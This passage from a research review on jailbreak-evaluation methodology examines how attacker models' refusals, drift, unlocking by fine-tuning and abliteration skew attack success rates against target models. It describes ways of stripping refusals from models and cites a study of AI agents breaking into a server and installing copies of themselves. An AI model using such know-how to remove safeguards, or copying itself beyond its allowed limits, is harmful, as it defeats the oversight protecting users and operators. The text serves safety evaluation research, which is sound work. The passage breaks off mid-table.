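| Rate with refusals counted as failures | 27.5% | 11.5% |
| Rate with refusals left out | 55% | 23% |

Leaving out the refusals gives a figure that is 20 points too high for target A and 12 points too low for target B. The two targets are equally robust on the whole benchmark, but either scoring method makes B look more than twice as safe as A.

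Target A is probably closer to most real cases. Developers train their models to refuse similar requests, so the requests an attacker refuses to write about are likely to be the ones its target refuses most reliably. Dropping them would make the target look less robust than it is. But an evaluator shouldn't assume this, since the target may be unexpectedly weak on the requests the attacker never sent.

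If the attacker's refusals depend on the target, as they may have in ADVERSA, dropping the refused turns also makes targets harder to compare, because each is left with a different set of requests. The evaluator could compare targets only on requests that the attacker attempted against all of them, but this would discard more of the seriously harmful requests.

### Reporting refusals both ways

A study can count refusals as failures, leave them out, or publish both figures. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) publishes both. In its tests, AI agents were told to break into a deliberately vulnerable server in a sandbox and install a working copy of a language model there. The agents were attacking a server rather than another model, but many refused the task, so the same choice about how to count refusals applies.

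Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model, refused 77 of 124 runs (62%) at the first stage of the test. It succeeded in nine runs, which is 19% of the runs it attempted and 7% of all runs. The table also gives a worst-case upper limit, which counts every refused run as a success.

| Model and stage | Runs refused | Success, refusals left out | Success, all runs | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, stage 1 | 77 of 124 (62%) | 19% | 7% | 69% |
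| Qwen3.5-122B, stage 2 | 0 of 114 (0%) | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, stage 3 | 327 of 421 (78%) | 6% | 1% | 79% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, stage 1 | 11 of 59 (19%) | 33% | 27% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4, stage 1 | 46 of 82 (56%) | 33% | 15% | 71% |

Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 both have a 33% success rate when refusals are left out, but Qwen3.6-27B succeeded almost twice as often over all runs. Leaving out refusals also changes which stage looks easiest for Qwen3.5-122B. Stage 1 seems much easier than stage 2 without refusals (19% against 9%) but slightly harder with them (7% against 9%).

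The rate over all runs describes what happened when someone gave the model this task with these instructions. The rate without refusals is closer to a measure of what the model can do when it attempts the task, subject to the selection problem above. The same distinction applies to jailbreak tests. An evaluator who wants to know how a target stands up to an ordinary attacker that sometimes refuses can use the rate over all requests. The rate without refusals, reported with the worst-case range, is a better starting point for estimating how the target would stand up to the same attacker if it no longer refused.

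The study reports both figures in the body of the paper, but people who read only the abstract may miss one. The abstract puts Qwen3.5-122B's success at 6–19% "of attempts", which excludes refused runs. When all runs are counted, its success rate ranges from 1% to 9% across the same three stages.

The table also shows that a single refusal rate can misrepresent a model. Qwen3.5-122B refused in none of its runs at stage 2 and in 78% at stage 3, and Air and colleagues found that its refusals depended on how the instructions framed the task. GPT-4's 85% refusal rate in the ADVERSA trials likewise applies to GPT-4 with the instructions used in those trials.

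Attackers can lose turns to delivery failures and timeouts as well as refusals. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests automated red-teaming services rather than the agents they attack. It notes that a delivery failure or timeout doesn't show that the agent resisted, and it separates unsuccessful attacks from runs with too little evidence to judge. A robustness report could likewise add a "not tested" category alongside successes and failures.

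Someone then has to decide which lost turns belong in that category. *RealCLI* (2026), which tests command-line agents with a model playing the user, has a sensible rule. If a session ends before the simulated user has sent all its planned messages, the missing messages count against the simulated user only if it caused the gap, for instance by refusing, stopping early or going off script while the agent was still responding. In a jailbreak test, this rule would keep an attacker's refusal from counting in the target's favour, but would still credit a target that ended the conversation on its own.

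### Attacker drift

An attacker can also stop attacking without refusing. In ADVERSA's early trial runs of up to 30 turns, the attacker began to drift from its goal after about 15 turns. By turns 20 to 30, it was thanking the target for its insights and sending messages unrelated to the objective.

Owiredu-Ashley attributes this to the attacker being trained on single messages rather than long conversations. As a conversation grows, the target's courteous prose makes up more of the attacker's input, and the attacker's own writing shifts towards that style. He therefore cut the limit to ten turns and instructed the attacker to keep to its objective.

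Models with no harmful goal drift in a similar way. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models play customers and sellers in more than 2,500 conversations, mostly about hotels, cars and supplies. In 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the setting, one of the models dropped its role and began to talk like its partner. For example, a customer might start recommending the hotel's packages. Booking a hotel room is harmless, so safety training is unlikely to be the cause. An attacker that drifts from its role is therefore not necessarily refusing the task.

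This drift began at turn 7.6 on average, so a ten-turn limit may not be short enough to prevent it. But Llama-3.1-70B, the base model of ADVERSA's attacker, drifted in only 9.1% of these conversations. This somewhat supports the idea that fine-tuning on single messages was the cause in ADVERSA, though Shekkizhar and colleagues' conversations were also much shorter than 30 turns, and selling a hotel room is a different task from attacking a model.

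Explicit instructions to stay in role reduced role drift but did not eliminate it, and reasoning models drifted only slightly less often than others (32.8% against 37.7%). Requiring each message to begin with a statement of the speaker's role worked better, lowering the rate to about 9%. The drift did not show up in the usual measure of success, because 93% of all conversations ended in a completed transaction and the researchers looked for drift only among those.

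ADVERSA's scores have the same limitation. Each judge saw the objective and the target's latest reply, but not the attacker's message before it. If the attacker had switched to small talk, the target would have answered with small talk. The lowest score on the scale covers replies with "no relevant content", so that answer could have scored about the same as a firm refusal.

This affects one of the study's main observations. Failed conversations settled at scores of 1 and 2 by rounds 6 to 10, which Owiredu-Ashley takes as a sign that the targets had detected the attack and become more resistant. He may be right, but an attacker drifting from its goal would produce the same pattern. The logs include the attacker's messages, and reading those from the later rounds would help determine which explanation is correct.

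It also means that Gemini's range of 20% to 60% accounts only for refusals. If some of the 37 attacks in its failed conversations had strayed from their goal or weakened, the true upper limit would be higher, and the same would apply to Claude and GPT-5.2.

### Scoring whether the attacker kept to its goal

*ATTCK-R* (Rahman, Rohde and colleagues, 2026) reports that most safety-trained models refuse to act as attackers. It distinguishes outright refusals from correctly formatted messages that contain no real attack. A program that checks only for refusals or for the right format will accept these messages and send them on.

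A softened attack is even harder to count because it still contains a kind of attack. Suppose the assigned goal is a phishing email and the attacker asks the target how people can recognise one. The message is on topic, but it might be a poor attempt, a deliberate first step, or a sign that the attacker didn't want to write the real request. These cases can't be told apart with a list of phrases. Someone has to compare the message with the goal and, in a gradual attack, also read the messages around it.

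He and colleagues score attackers' messages automatically with two measures. A guard model, a classifier trained to spot harmful text, labels each message safe, controversial or unsafe. A separate program turns the message and the original goal into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and calculates how similar they are. Having both helps in the phishing example, because a question about recognising phishing emails would probably score as similar to the goal, but the guard model would probably label it safe. A message that had drifted into small talk would be safe and also have low similarity to the goal.

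The researchers found that many failed conversations became harmless in their later turns, which they call harmfulness drift. It was more common against gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, than against the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. An evaluator who looked only at success rates would have attributed all of those failures to gpt-oss-20b's defences. The target may still be partly responsible, since its refusals could have pushed the attacker towards harmless messages.

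He and colleagues judge whether a message is too mild for its place in the conversation by comparing it with messages from successful attacks on the same target. This is reasonable for training an attacker, which is their purpose, but it works less well for measuring robustness. Very robust targets, for which it matters most whether a message was too mild, provide few successful attacks to compare with.

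The closest thing to a direct score for how well an attacker keeps to its goal comes from outside jailbreak research. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses Petri, a tool in which one model, the auditor, stages a scenario to see whether a target model misbehaves. Each audit starts from a written instruction that states its purpose, and two judge models rate from 1 to 10 how well the audit kept to that purpose. The judges are instructed to rate the auditor's attempt rather than the target's behaviour, so an auditor can get full marks even if the target did nothing wrong.

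The score was useful when the researchers tried to make audits more realistic. They had a copy of the target comment on each of the auditor's planned actions, and the auditor then revised its plans. This made audits harder to tell from real use, but they also adhered less closely to their purpose, especially when GPT-5.5 was the target. In a small test with ten audits per condition, the researchers replaced GPT-5.5 with another model in one role at a time. Adherence recovered only when the other model wrote the comments. GPT-5.5's comments had taken the audit's purpose into account about 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Claude Opus 4.8.

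GPT-5.5 also showed less misbehaviour in the more realistic audits, while the other three targets showed more. The drop remained when Ahlqvist and colleagues used an adherence score to check the audits that had kept to their purpose, so GPT-5.5 did not look better just because its audits had strayed from their purpose.

A jailbreak evaluator could make the same check. A separate judge would read the assigned goal and the attacker's messages and mark each message as a real attempt, a softened one or no attempt. The judge would not see the target's replies, because a refusal may lead it to assume that the message before it was harmful. The share of real attempts would directly estimate e, the chance of a valid attempt, whereas a refusal count gives only an upper limit. For Gemini in ADVERSA, that limit is 38 out of 41, or 93%.

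The evaluator would need to check the judge against human readers, particularly on gradual attacks, where the attacker may send a mild message on purpose. Ahlqvist and colleagues used human labels on 65 transcripts to help choose their judging method, but they had picked those transcripts for signs that the target knew it was in a test, so the labels are weaker evidence that the adherence score is accurate. The judge may also have had safety training. If it declined to read the most harmful messages, the evaluator would be missing data on the same requests that a reluctant attacker tends to refuse.

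## What removing safety training by fine-tuning does to an attacker

An evaluator can try to prevent attacker refusals by fine-tuning away the attacker's safety training before the test, as Panfilov and colleagues did to "unlock" the attackers in their grid. This fine-tuning can also change other behaviour, so in an appendix they compare the models' scores on general benchmarks before and after unlocking.

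Fine-tuning changed scores on MMLU-Pro, the exam used to calculate the capability gap, by at most 4 percentage points, but it lowered scores on IFEval by as much as 18. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as writing a whole letter in lower case. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-7B were among the models whose IFEval scores fell sharply, while Llama-3.3-70B's score barely fell.

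The MMLU-Pro changes hardly matter. Even a 4-point loss, from 0.62 to 0.58, would only lower the success rate against a target at 0.62 from 31% to 25% on the grid's median curve. The IFEval losses are more worrying because an attacker has to follow a detailed brief covering its role, its goal and the format of its messages. IFEval also has 541 prompts, so two equally good models that score around 80% would rarely differ by more than 5 points by chance.

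A model's size doesn't seem to determine how much instruction-following ability it loses. Both Qwen models lost a lot, even though the larger has ten times as many parameters as the smaller. Llama-3.3-70B is about as large as Qwen2.5-72B but was barely affected. Three models are too few to say what determines the loss, but the Llama result shows that unlocking can leave instruction-following nearly intact.

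### Why knowledge survives better

Fine-tuning can damage instruction-following even when it is unrelated to refusals. *InstructReplay* (2026) fine-tuned three chat models on factual questions and answers from two domains. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), compared with about 340 for the original models' answers to general instructions. After training, one model was asked for a letter in all lower case and wrote a single sentence that was not all in lower case. Across 60 fine-tuned versions, those whose answers had shortened most tended to lose most on IFEval (rank correlation 0.77).

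The paper's hypothesis is that the models learned the short, direct style of their training answers along with the facts. A multiple-choice test can miss this kind of damage if it only checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability, because the model doesn't have to write anything.

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) found a similar pattern in Qwen3.6-27B, a much newer model. Training it on true or false accounts of a fact left its general knowledge intact but made it somewhat worse at following instructions. The drop was five to eight points larger with the false accounts. Neither study set out to remove refusals, so some of the loss in the unlocked attackers may be an ordinary side effect of fine-tuning.

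As a control, the evaluator could fine-tune a second copy of each attacker on a similar amount of harmless material and run IFEval on both copies. If both lost 18 points, removing refusals wouldn't be the cause, and a different style of training data might avoid the loss.

### Attackers that answer the request themselves

Some of the unlocked attackers wrote out the harmful information themselves instead of writing a message to get it from the target. A count of refusals would not include this failure.

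An attacker's brief asks the model to write a message for another model, and within that request is a second one, the harmful goal. Before unlocking, the model would often have refused on seeing the harmful goal. Unlocking teaches it to comply with harmful requests, and it may learn to answer them wherever they appear, even in a brief that asks for something else. This is only a guess at the cause, but it would be consistent with how the models in *InstructReplay* carried the style of their training answers into unrelated tasks.

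The target then receives a text that contains no request. It may decline to discuss the text or make a harmless comment, and the judge will record a failed attack.

The error can also make the target look less robust than it is. If the target summarises or tidies up what the attacker sent, its reply may contain enough harmful material for the judge to record a jailbreak, even though the target added nothing new. This is one of the few ways a poor attacker can have that effect. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper on training an attacker model, guards against a similar problem by rejecting any jailbreak attempt that already contains the prohibited content and merely asks for a superficial change, such as a translation. A benchmark that uses unlocked attackers could apply the same rule.

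The two automatic measures that He and colleagues use to detect weak attacks wouldn't catch this failure. When the attacker answers the harmful request itself, its message is plainly unsafe and very close in meaning to the assigned goal, so both measures would rate it as an excellent attack. A judge that reads the attacker's messages needs to check whether each one asks the target for anything.

Panfilov and colleagues had the most trouble removing safety training from their smallest models, which often became incoherent. Counting refusals would not reveal this incoherence either.

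### Less refusal, but weaker instruction-following

Unlocking makes an attacker less likely to refuse but can make it worse at carrying out its brief. As a hypothetical example, suppose the brief has four requirements, the attacker meets each one independently 90% of the time, and a message is a valid attempt only if it meets all four. Then 66% of its messages are valid, since 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. If unlocking lowers the rate for each requirement to 72%, the share of valid messages falls by more than half, to 27%.

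The table applies this to a target that complies with one in ten valid attempts. It assumes a limit of 25 attempts per request, as in the grid, and an original attacker that refuses 85% of the time.

| Attacker | Refusals | Chance of meeting each requirement | Valid messages | ASR@25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85% | 90% | 10% | 22% |
| Unlocked, with an 18-point loss | 0% | 72% | 27% | 49% |
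| Unlocked, with no loss | 0% | 90% | 66% | 82% |

Unlocking is worthwhile because it more than doubles the success rate, but the target still looks much safer than it would against an attacker that had lost only its refusals. The example probably exaggerates the damage. An IFEval score doesn't measure the chance of meeting one requirement of an attacker's brief, and a model that ignores one requirement is likely to ignore others in the same message, so more of its messages meet every requirement than the example suggests.

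With these numbers, unlocking helps only if the original attacker refuses more than 59% of the time. Below that, the attacker loses more valid messages to poor instruction-following than it gains from greater willingness. GPT-4 refused 85% of the time in Owiredu-Ashley's trials, well above the threshold, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused only 31% of the time in the medical study by Sheoran and Hao. The real threshold will differ between models, so it makes sense to test an attacker before and after unlocking rather than assume the unlocked version is stronger.

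A harmless secret-keeping test would measure the loss of skill more directly than IFEval does, and it could also help explain Qwen3's failures. Wallace and colleagues use tasks of this kind. In some, the target is told never to reveal a PIN, and a program checks whether the attacker has obtained it. If an unlocked attacker obtained fewer PINs than the original did, the difference would be a fair estimate of how much skill it had lost through unlocking.

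### Uneven unlocking and the capability trend

Unlocking seems to have worked worst on the least capable attackers in the grid. Some of their failures may therefore be due to poor unlocking rather than low capability. If so, attack success rises less steeply with capability than measured.

The size of this effect depends on how many of the weak attackers' messages were invalid, meaning that they were incoherent or answered the request themselves. On the median curve, against a target with an MMLU-Pro score of 0.62, an attacker scoring 0.25 succeeds on 3% of requests and an attacker scoring 0.62 succeeds on 31%. Suppose some of the weaker attacker's messages are invalid but all of the stronger attacker's are valid. The table shows the weaker attacker's estimated success rate if all its messages had been valid, and the recalculated slope between the two attackers. The estimates treat the 25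 attempts as independent.

| Valid messages from the weaker attacker | Its success rate if all were valid | Corrected slope |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3% | 1.73 |
| 50% | 6% | 1.28 |
| 25% | 11% | 0.83 |

If the weaker attacker wasted half of its messages, about a quarter of the slope would be an artefact of unlocking. It would have to waste about 92% of them for the slope to disappear. Poor unlocking could therefore make the trend look considerably stronger than it is, but is unlikely to have produced all of it.

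The distortion may also be smaller than this. Qwen2.5-72B's IFEval score fell sharply, and damage to one of the larger attackers would make the slope too shallow rather than too steep. The smallest models might also have written incoherent attacks without unlocking, because the brief was too complicated for them. In that case, their incoherence would be part of their low capability and should not be corrected for.

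One check that needs only the existing results is to refit the line without the smallest attackers. The slope is a better test than the correlation, which would probably fall even if the underlying relationship were the same, because a narrower range of attackers weakens a correlation. If the slope stayed near its original value, the badly unlocked models would not be driving the trend.

Another check is to compare attackers whose IFEval scores fell by similar amounts. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B both lost heavily, so unequal losses are less likely to explain a difference in their success rates. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B can also be compared, because they are similar in size but only the Qwen model lost much. If instruction-following matters a great deal to an attacker, Qwen2.5-72B should have a lower success rate than its MMLU-Pro score predicts, and Llama-3.3-70B should not.

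The grid's other result is that more capable targets are harder to break. Uneven unlocking of the attackers can't easily explain this, because the same pool of attackers tested every target.

### Helpful-only models

A developer can keep a version of its model that it never trained to refuse, so it may not need to remove refusals by fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used such a version of GPT-4o to study how narrow training can cause broader misbehaviour. In principle, a model like this avoids the damage caused by removing refusals.

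Not every helpful-only model is made by fine-tuning away safety training. Anthropic has described the helpful-only versions of Claude Opus 4.6 as having safeguards and harmlessness training removed, which might mean that Anthropic left the training out or undid it afterwards.

Helpful-only models can also refuse. *Mis generalization of helpful only fine tuning*, a study from the MATS and Anthropic Fellows research programmes, examined helpful-only versions of three Claude models, along with Jinx-32B, a helpful-only version of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. It didn't use them as attackers, so the last column of the table is an inference.

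| Helpful-only model | Finding | Possible effect in an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Often refused harmful prompts, and often expressed regret after a harmful answer | Lost turns, and withdrawal partway through an attack |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Sometimes refused harmful prompts, and supported users' delusions | Lost turns, and drift towards agreeing with the target |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Supported users' delusions | Drift towards agreeing with the target |
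| Jinx-32B | Often expressed regret after a harmful answer, and supported users' delusions | Withdrawal, and drift towards agreeing with the target |

The model expressed this regret when a user questioned it about a harmful answer it had just given. In a jailbreak test, a target's refusal can prompt similar regret in the attacker, since refusals often include an explanation of why the request was wrong. An attacker that then disowns its earlier messages has stopped attacking, even if it readily complied with the original brief.

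The researchers also trained ordinary safety-trained models to comply with harmful requests, and these models very often expressed regret too. Unlocked attackers may therefore have the same weakness. It would probably weaken an attack more in a long conversation than in a few rounds of PAIR, which may be another reason Crescendo ranked below PAIR and TAP when Panfilov and colleagues ran all three with unlocked attackers. They could check the transcripts for attackers that apologised or changed sides after a refusal.

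A model may still refuse harmful requests even if its fine-tuning included no refusals. In another experiment, the researchers started with base models, which have learned to predict text but not to act as assistants. They taught these models to follow instructions using only harmless mathematics conversations. Some of the models still often refused harmful requests, probably because the text they first learned from includes many examples of chatbots refusing. A developer that uses a helpful-only attacker should therefore count its refusals, just as it would with any other attacker.

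Most of these problems seem avoidable. When the researchers trained models to have a consistent character as a willing assistant, instead of only training away refusals, the models expressed much less regret. They still supported users' delusions, though, so an attacker trained this way could probably still drift into agreeing with its target.

### How laboratories use them, and who has access

Wallace and colleagues used an internal OpenAI helpful-only model as an attacker in two experiments. In the first, they left the model unchanged and compared making separate attempts with testing an attack on the target and revising it based on the result, using the same number of queries for each. Revising had a higher success rate, and its advantage grew with the number of queries. In the second, they trained a helpful-only model to attack a target that was also learning.

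In both experiments, the attacker tried to make a target break its system or developer instructions, as in the PIN task, rather than produce harmful content. A safety-trained attacker might well have accepted most of these tasks. The paper doesn't compare the helpful-only model with a safety-trained version, so it can't show how much an attacker benefits from not refusing.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red, the paper's main attacker, from GPT-5.5, which the paper calls "our best frontier model at the time" and does not describe as a helpful-only model. The researchers mixed some of OpenAI's standard exercises into the training to preserve instruction following and other skills. They evidently saw a risk that training a model to attack would weaken the abilities it needed to do so, the same risk that appears in the unlocked models' IFEval scores.

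Developers rarely share helpful-only models outside the company, and even the Claude ones went to researchers in a programme connected with Anthropic. Government testers sometimes get models with external safeguards switched off instead. OpenAI reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's models without their cyber classifiers. These separate programs screen for dangerous cyber requests, so switching them off doesn't remove any refusals the model itself has learned.

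Most outside groups therefore have to unlock an open-weight model, edit its weights or train their own attacker. Training an attacker doesn't require starting from an unlocked model, since *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports turning a safety-trained model into an effective attacker.

If a developer reports that its target resisted 95% of requests from an internal helpful-only attacker, and an outside group finds 99% with an unlocked one, the outside result doesn't confirm the developer's. The unlocked attacker may have been less capable, or it may have used some of its turns to answer the requests itself. Developers could make the figures easier to compare by also testing the target with a public attacker, so that outside groups could repeat the test.

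## Abliterated models as attackers

An evaluator who wants an attacker that refuses less can also use an abliterated model. Abliteration edits a model's weights to weaken its tendency to refuse, without ordinary fine-tuning. It takes less compute than fine-tuning. Many abliterated models are free to download, so an evaluator may use one without knowing how well the edit worked.

### Refusal as a direction

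A language model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations. This list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a concept can correspond to a direction in that space. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such a direction for refusal. When they suppressed it, chat models that had refused nearly all of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests refused far fewer, and strengthening it made the models refuse harmless requests too. Abliteration makes the suppression permanent by editing the model's weights.

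In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found that they correspond to different directions. Refusals on safety grounds resemble each other more than they resemble refusals of tasks that the model can't do or that the user hasn't specified properly. Strengthening or weakening any of the directions had much the same effect on how often the model refused, which partly supports the original single-direction account. But some components of refusal remained after ablation, so ablating one direction may not remove every refusal.

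Abliterated models are easy to confuse with community "uncensored" models. A forum post, *what does abliteration actually cost*, notes that uncensored models have been available since at least 2023 and that early ones were fine-tuned on data without refusals. Some people now use "uncensored" for both abliterated and fine-tuned models, so if a paper describes its attacker only as "uncensored", readers can't tell which side effects to expect.

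### Young's five pairs of models

The developer of a newer abliteration method claims that direction-based edits increasingly fail on recent models. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) tested this claim on five pairs of open-weight models, each with an older and a newer release. Young applied three direction-based edits to every model, plus a fourth on the smallest pair. He also applied the newer method, which searches for a change to the weights that suppresses refusal, without looking for a direction. He then sent each edited model 972 harmful prompts not used in the editing. WildGuard, an automatic judge, labelled each reply as a refusal or not.

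The table shows how much more often the newer release refused than the older one, in percentage points. A negative number means the newer release refused less often.

| Older and newer release | Unedited | After direction-based edits (average) | After the optimisation-based edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
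| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral-Small-2409, Mistral-Small-3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

The OLMo pair fits the developer's claim well. The two unedited models refused about equally often, but the newer one kept far more of its refusals after direction-based edits and slightly fewer after the other edit. The Mistral pair doesn't fit the claim at all. The newer Mistral model refused more often than its predecessor before editing but about as often afterwards, so the edits reduced refusals more in the newer model.

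Most of these differences could be due to chance. The search for a good edit has a random element, and Young ran each edit only once on the four larger pairs. When he repeated every edit on the smallest pair, the refusal rates typically moved by 9 points and in one case by 25, and the 14-point increase after the optimisation-based edit disappeared. If edits to the larger models vary as much from run to run, only 5 of the 16 separate comparisons on those pairs show differences larger than chance would readily produce. Young also considered the alternative assumption that runs vary less when few refusals remain. Of the changes in the table, only the OLMo increase after direction-based edits stands out under both assumptions.

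The choice of prompts also affected the results. Of the 972 prompts, 200 were requests for malicious code that Young compiled, and the rest came from public benchmarks. After direction-based edits, the newer Gemma model refused the code requests 49 percentage points more often than its predecessor but refused the public prompts 7 points less often. The overall increase of 4.7 points therefore comes entirely from the code requests. If an evaluator checks a Gemma attacker on a general benchmark and then uses it to write attacks about malware, the attacker could refuse more often than the benchmark suggested.

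Nobody compared WildGuard's labels with human labels for these edited models. WildGuard and the OLMo models also come from the same developer and share some training data, which might affect the study's clearest result, an increase of 36.9 points. The increase was 32.3 points with a second judge from another developer, so the choice of judge doesn't explain much of it.

### How much refusal the label can hide

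How often a particular attacker still refuses matters more to an evaluator than whether newer models resist abliteration. The next table gives the share of the 972 prompts that each newer release refused before editing and after Young's most and least effective edits.

| Newer release | Unedited | Most effective edit | Least effective edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9% | 14.0% | 74.3% |
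| Gemma-4-31B | 89.3% | 0.6% | 90.1% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.1% | 10.8% | 68.3% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 73.6% | 4.0% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.5% | 18.0% | 73.8% |

All the edited models in the table are abliterated. One version of Gemma-4-31B refused almost nothing, while another refused as often as the original.

Abliteration can lower refusal rates further than Young's best results, because he kept every edit within the same modest limits. He also tested eight abliterated models that other people had published, and four of them refused less than his best version of the same model. Across all the abliterated versions of Qwen3.8-27B, the refusal rate ranged from 1.4%, for one published release, to 74.3%.

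Suppose an attacker refuses to write attacks as often as it refuses direct requests. In the two-probability model from the first section, e would then be 0.986 for the most willing version of Qwen3.8-27B and 0.257 for the least willing. Against a target that complies with one valid attempt in ten, with ten attempts per request, the first would succeed on 65% of requests and the second on 23%. Two laboratories could therefore report success rates that differ almost threefold for the same target, even if both said they had used an abliterated Qwen3.8-27B.

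The same problem can arise when an evaluator upgrades to a newer attacker. After direction-based edits, the older OLMo model refused an average of 21% of prompts and the newer one 58%. Under the same assumptions, the newer attacker's valid attempts would have to succeed nearly twice as often as the older one's to give the same score. Otherwise the upgrade would make targets look safer, even if the newer model wrote better attacks.

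The assumption that a model refuses attack briefs as often as direct requests could be wrong in either direction. A brief asks for a message to another model and may describe the work as safety testing, so a model might refuse it less often than a request for the harmful content itself. But safety training may also cover requests to write jailbreaks, which could make refusals more common. Panfilov and colleagues checked their fine-tuned attackers by sending them HarmBench requests directly, which relies on the same assumption. An evaluator can avoid it by giving the attacker its actual brief and counting how often it writes a real attack.

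The publisher's own refusal count is not a safe substitute for an independent measurement. For one abliterated version of Qwen3.8-27B, the model card (the page describing the published model) reports no refusals on 100 prompts. When Young ran the same method with the same default settings, 59 refusals remained in one run and 63 in another. These counts were made by searching for refusal phrases in replies to the same prompts that the method uses to choose its edit. On Young's separate prompts, searching the opening of each reply for refusal phrases gave about the same average refusal rate as WildGuard, but for a typical model the two rates differed by 7 percentage points, in either direction.

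A low refusal rate doesn't guarantee useful answers. In Young's four larger pairs, another classifier judged only about 75% of the edited models' non-refusals to be harmful. The other quarter presumably included evasive, mild or incomplete answers. An attacker model that responded this way would write softened attacks.

Some open-weight models may become harder to abliterate because of how their developers train them to refuse. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) argues that abliteration works because ordinary refusals are short and alike. After abliteration, three small models trained to give longer refusals had refusal scores of 91 to 97 out of 100, compared with 14 to 21 for the ordinary versions. If developers adopt this kind of training, an evaluator's abliteration of a new model could appear to succeed but leave an attacker that still refuses nine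 requests in ten.

### Reasoning models

Young switched reasoning off in all his tests, but evaluators may want an attacker that reasons before it writes. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied four open reasoning models and found that part of the decision to refuse happens during reasoning. For some requests, one of the models refused or complied depending on the wording of the first sentence of its reasoning. Suppressing a refusal direction made all four models comply more often, but the technique worked less reliably than it had on models without reasoning.

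So some of an attacker's refusals may be partly random, and a larger budget of attempts would recover much of the loss. But the models in the study refused many other requests every time, particularly the model that its developer had trained to reason about safety policies, and more attempts wouldn't help with those requests.

### What the edit does to capability

Yamaguchi and colleagues found that suppressing the refusal direction also lowered scores on harmless reasoning benchmarks, typically by 5% to 30% in relative terms. A model that had solved 60% of the problems would then solve between 42% and 57%. They suppressed the direction while the model was running instead of editing the weights, so the losses in a downloaded abliterated model could differ.

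The capability-gap curve shows roughly how this would affect an attacker. If an attacker and its target both score 0.62 on MMLU-Pro, the median curve predicts success on 31% of requests. The prediction would fall to 27% if the attacker lost 5% of its score, and to 11% if it lost 30%. These losses come from reasoning benchmarks and may not carry over to a general exam like MMLU-Pro. But if a reasoning attacker did lose 30%, the target would look much safer even if the attacker never refused.

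Young found smaller losses. Across the 42 edited models in his main comparison, the average score on five benchmarks changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. The public releases that refused less than his best versions had average scores within a point of the originals', so a model can lose nearly all of its refusals without losing much general ability. Reasoning may explain some of the difference from the earlier study, because a small disturbance has more chances to cause an error in a long chain of reasoning than in a short answer. Young also kept only edits that disturbed the model by no more than a set amount, and the earlier study may have disturbed its models more.

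Abliteration may harm instruction-following less than unlocking did in the attacker-target grid. None of Young's 42 models lost more than 8 points on IFEval, while the unlocked attackers lost up to 18. He used different models, so this is only suggestive, but it is a reason to test both kinds of attacker instead of assuming that the more expensive method is better.

Average losses are a poor guide to how much capability an individual model has lost, and the usual check can miss a badly damaged one. People who abliterate models commonly measure the disturbance with the first-token KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the edited and original models assign to the first token of a harmless reply. A value near zero means that the probabilities are almost the same. In Young's results, this measure had almost no correlation with capability loss (−0.03). A measure that covered whole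 replies had a stronger correlation (−0.48), with larger disturbances going with larger losses.

The worst case came from a modified version of one of the edits, which Young tested separately on four models. The modified edit made Gemma-4-31B refuse less and passed the first-token check, but it lowered the model's scores on two programming tests by 53 and 34 points and its IFEval score by 10. A model can evidently begin its replies normally and get worse later in the reply. Attack messages are often long, so an evaluator who relied on the first-token figure could choose an attacker that doesn't refuse but can no longer follow its instructions.

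### Why evaluators use them

Researchers usually choose an abliterated attacker so that attacker refusals don't affect the score. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. It used abliterated Qwen models as attackers so that refusals "never confounded the measurement", but it doesn't report how often these models refused or compare them with the unedited versions. The attacks included PAIR and TAP, but none held a continuing conversation with the target.

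Franco used an abliterated Qwen3-32B to attack Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, then switched to an abliterated Qwen3.8-27B for the newer Claude Fable 5.1. Franco doesn't say which release of the second attacker this was, and versions of the same base model had refusal rates from 1.4% to 74.3% in Young's tests.

| Attack | Opus 4.8, first attacker | Fable 5, first attacker | Fable 5.1, second attacker |
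|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAP (one persuasive message) | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |

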